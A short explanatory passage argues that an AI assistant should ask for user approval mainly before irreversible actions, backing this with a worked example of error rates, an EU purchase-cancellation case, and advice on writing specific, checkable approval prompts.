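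Asking for approval only before irreversible actions is probably the best use of a user's attention. Suppose an AI assistant takes 2,000 actions over a few months, 100 of which can't be undone. It makes 20 mistakes, ten of them among those 100 actions. If it asks before every action and she properly reads one prompt in ten, she will stop about two mistakes, only one of them irreversible. If it asks only before the 100 irreversible actions and she reads 80% of those prompts, she will stop eight of the ten irreversible mistakes. The ten reversible mistakes will go through, and she will have to find and undo them herself. The 80% is a guess, but a company could measure the real figure by planting a few wrong actions in a test version.

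The scheme depends on the software correctly identifying which actions are irreversible. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for specific dates, so two €60 payments may need different treatment. The software should ask the user when it can't tell whether an action is reversible.

The wording of the prompt also matters. A parent who is asked "Allow messaging?" has nothing to check. If the prompt instead reads "Send to 24 people: Mia has a medical appointment and will miss training. You can't take this back", she can see the mistake in about three seconds.
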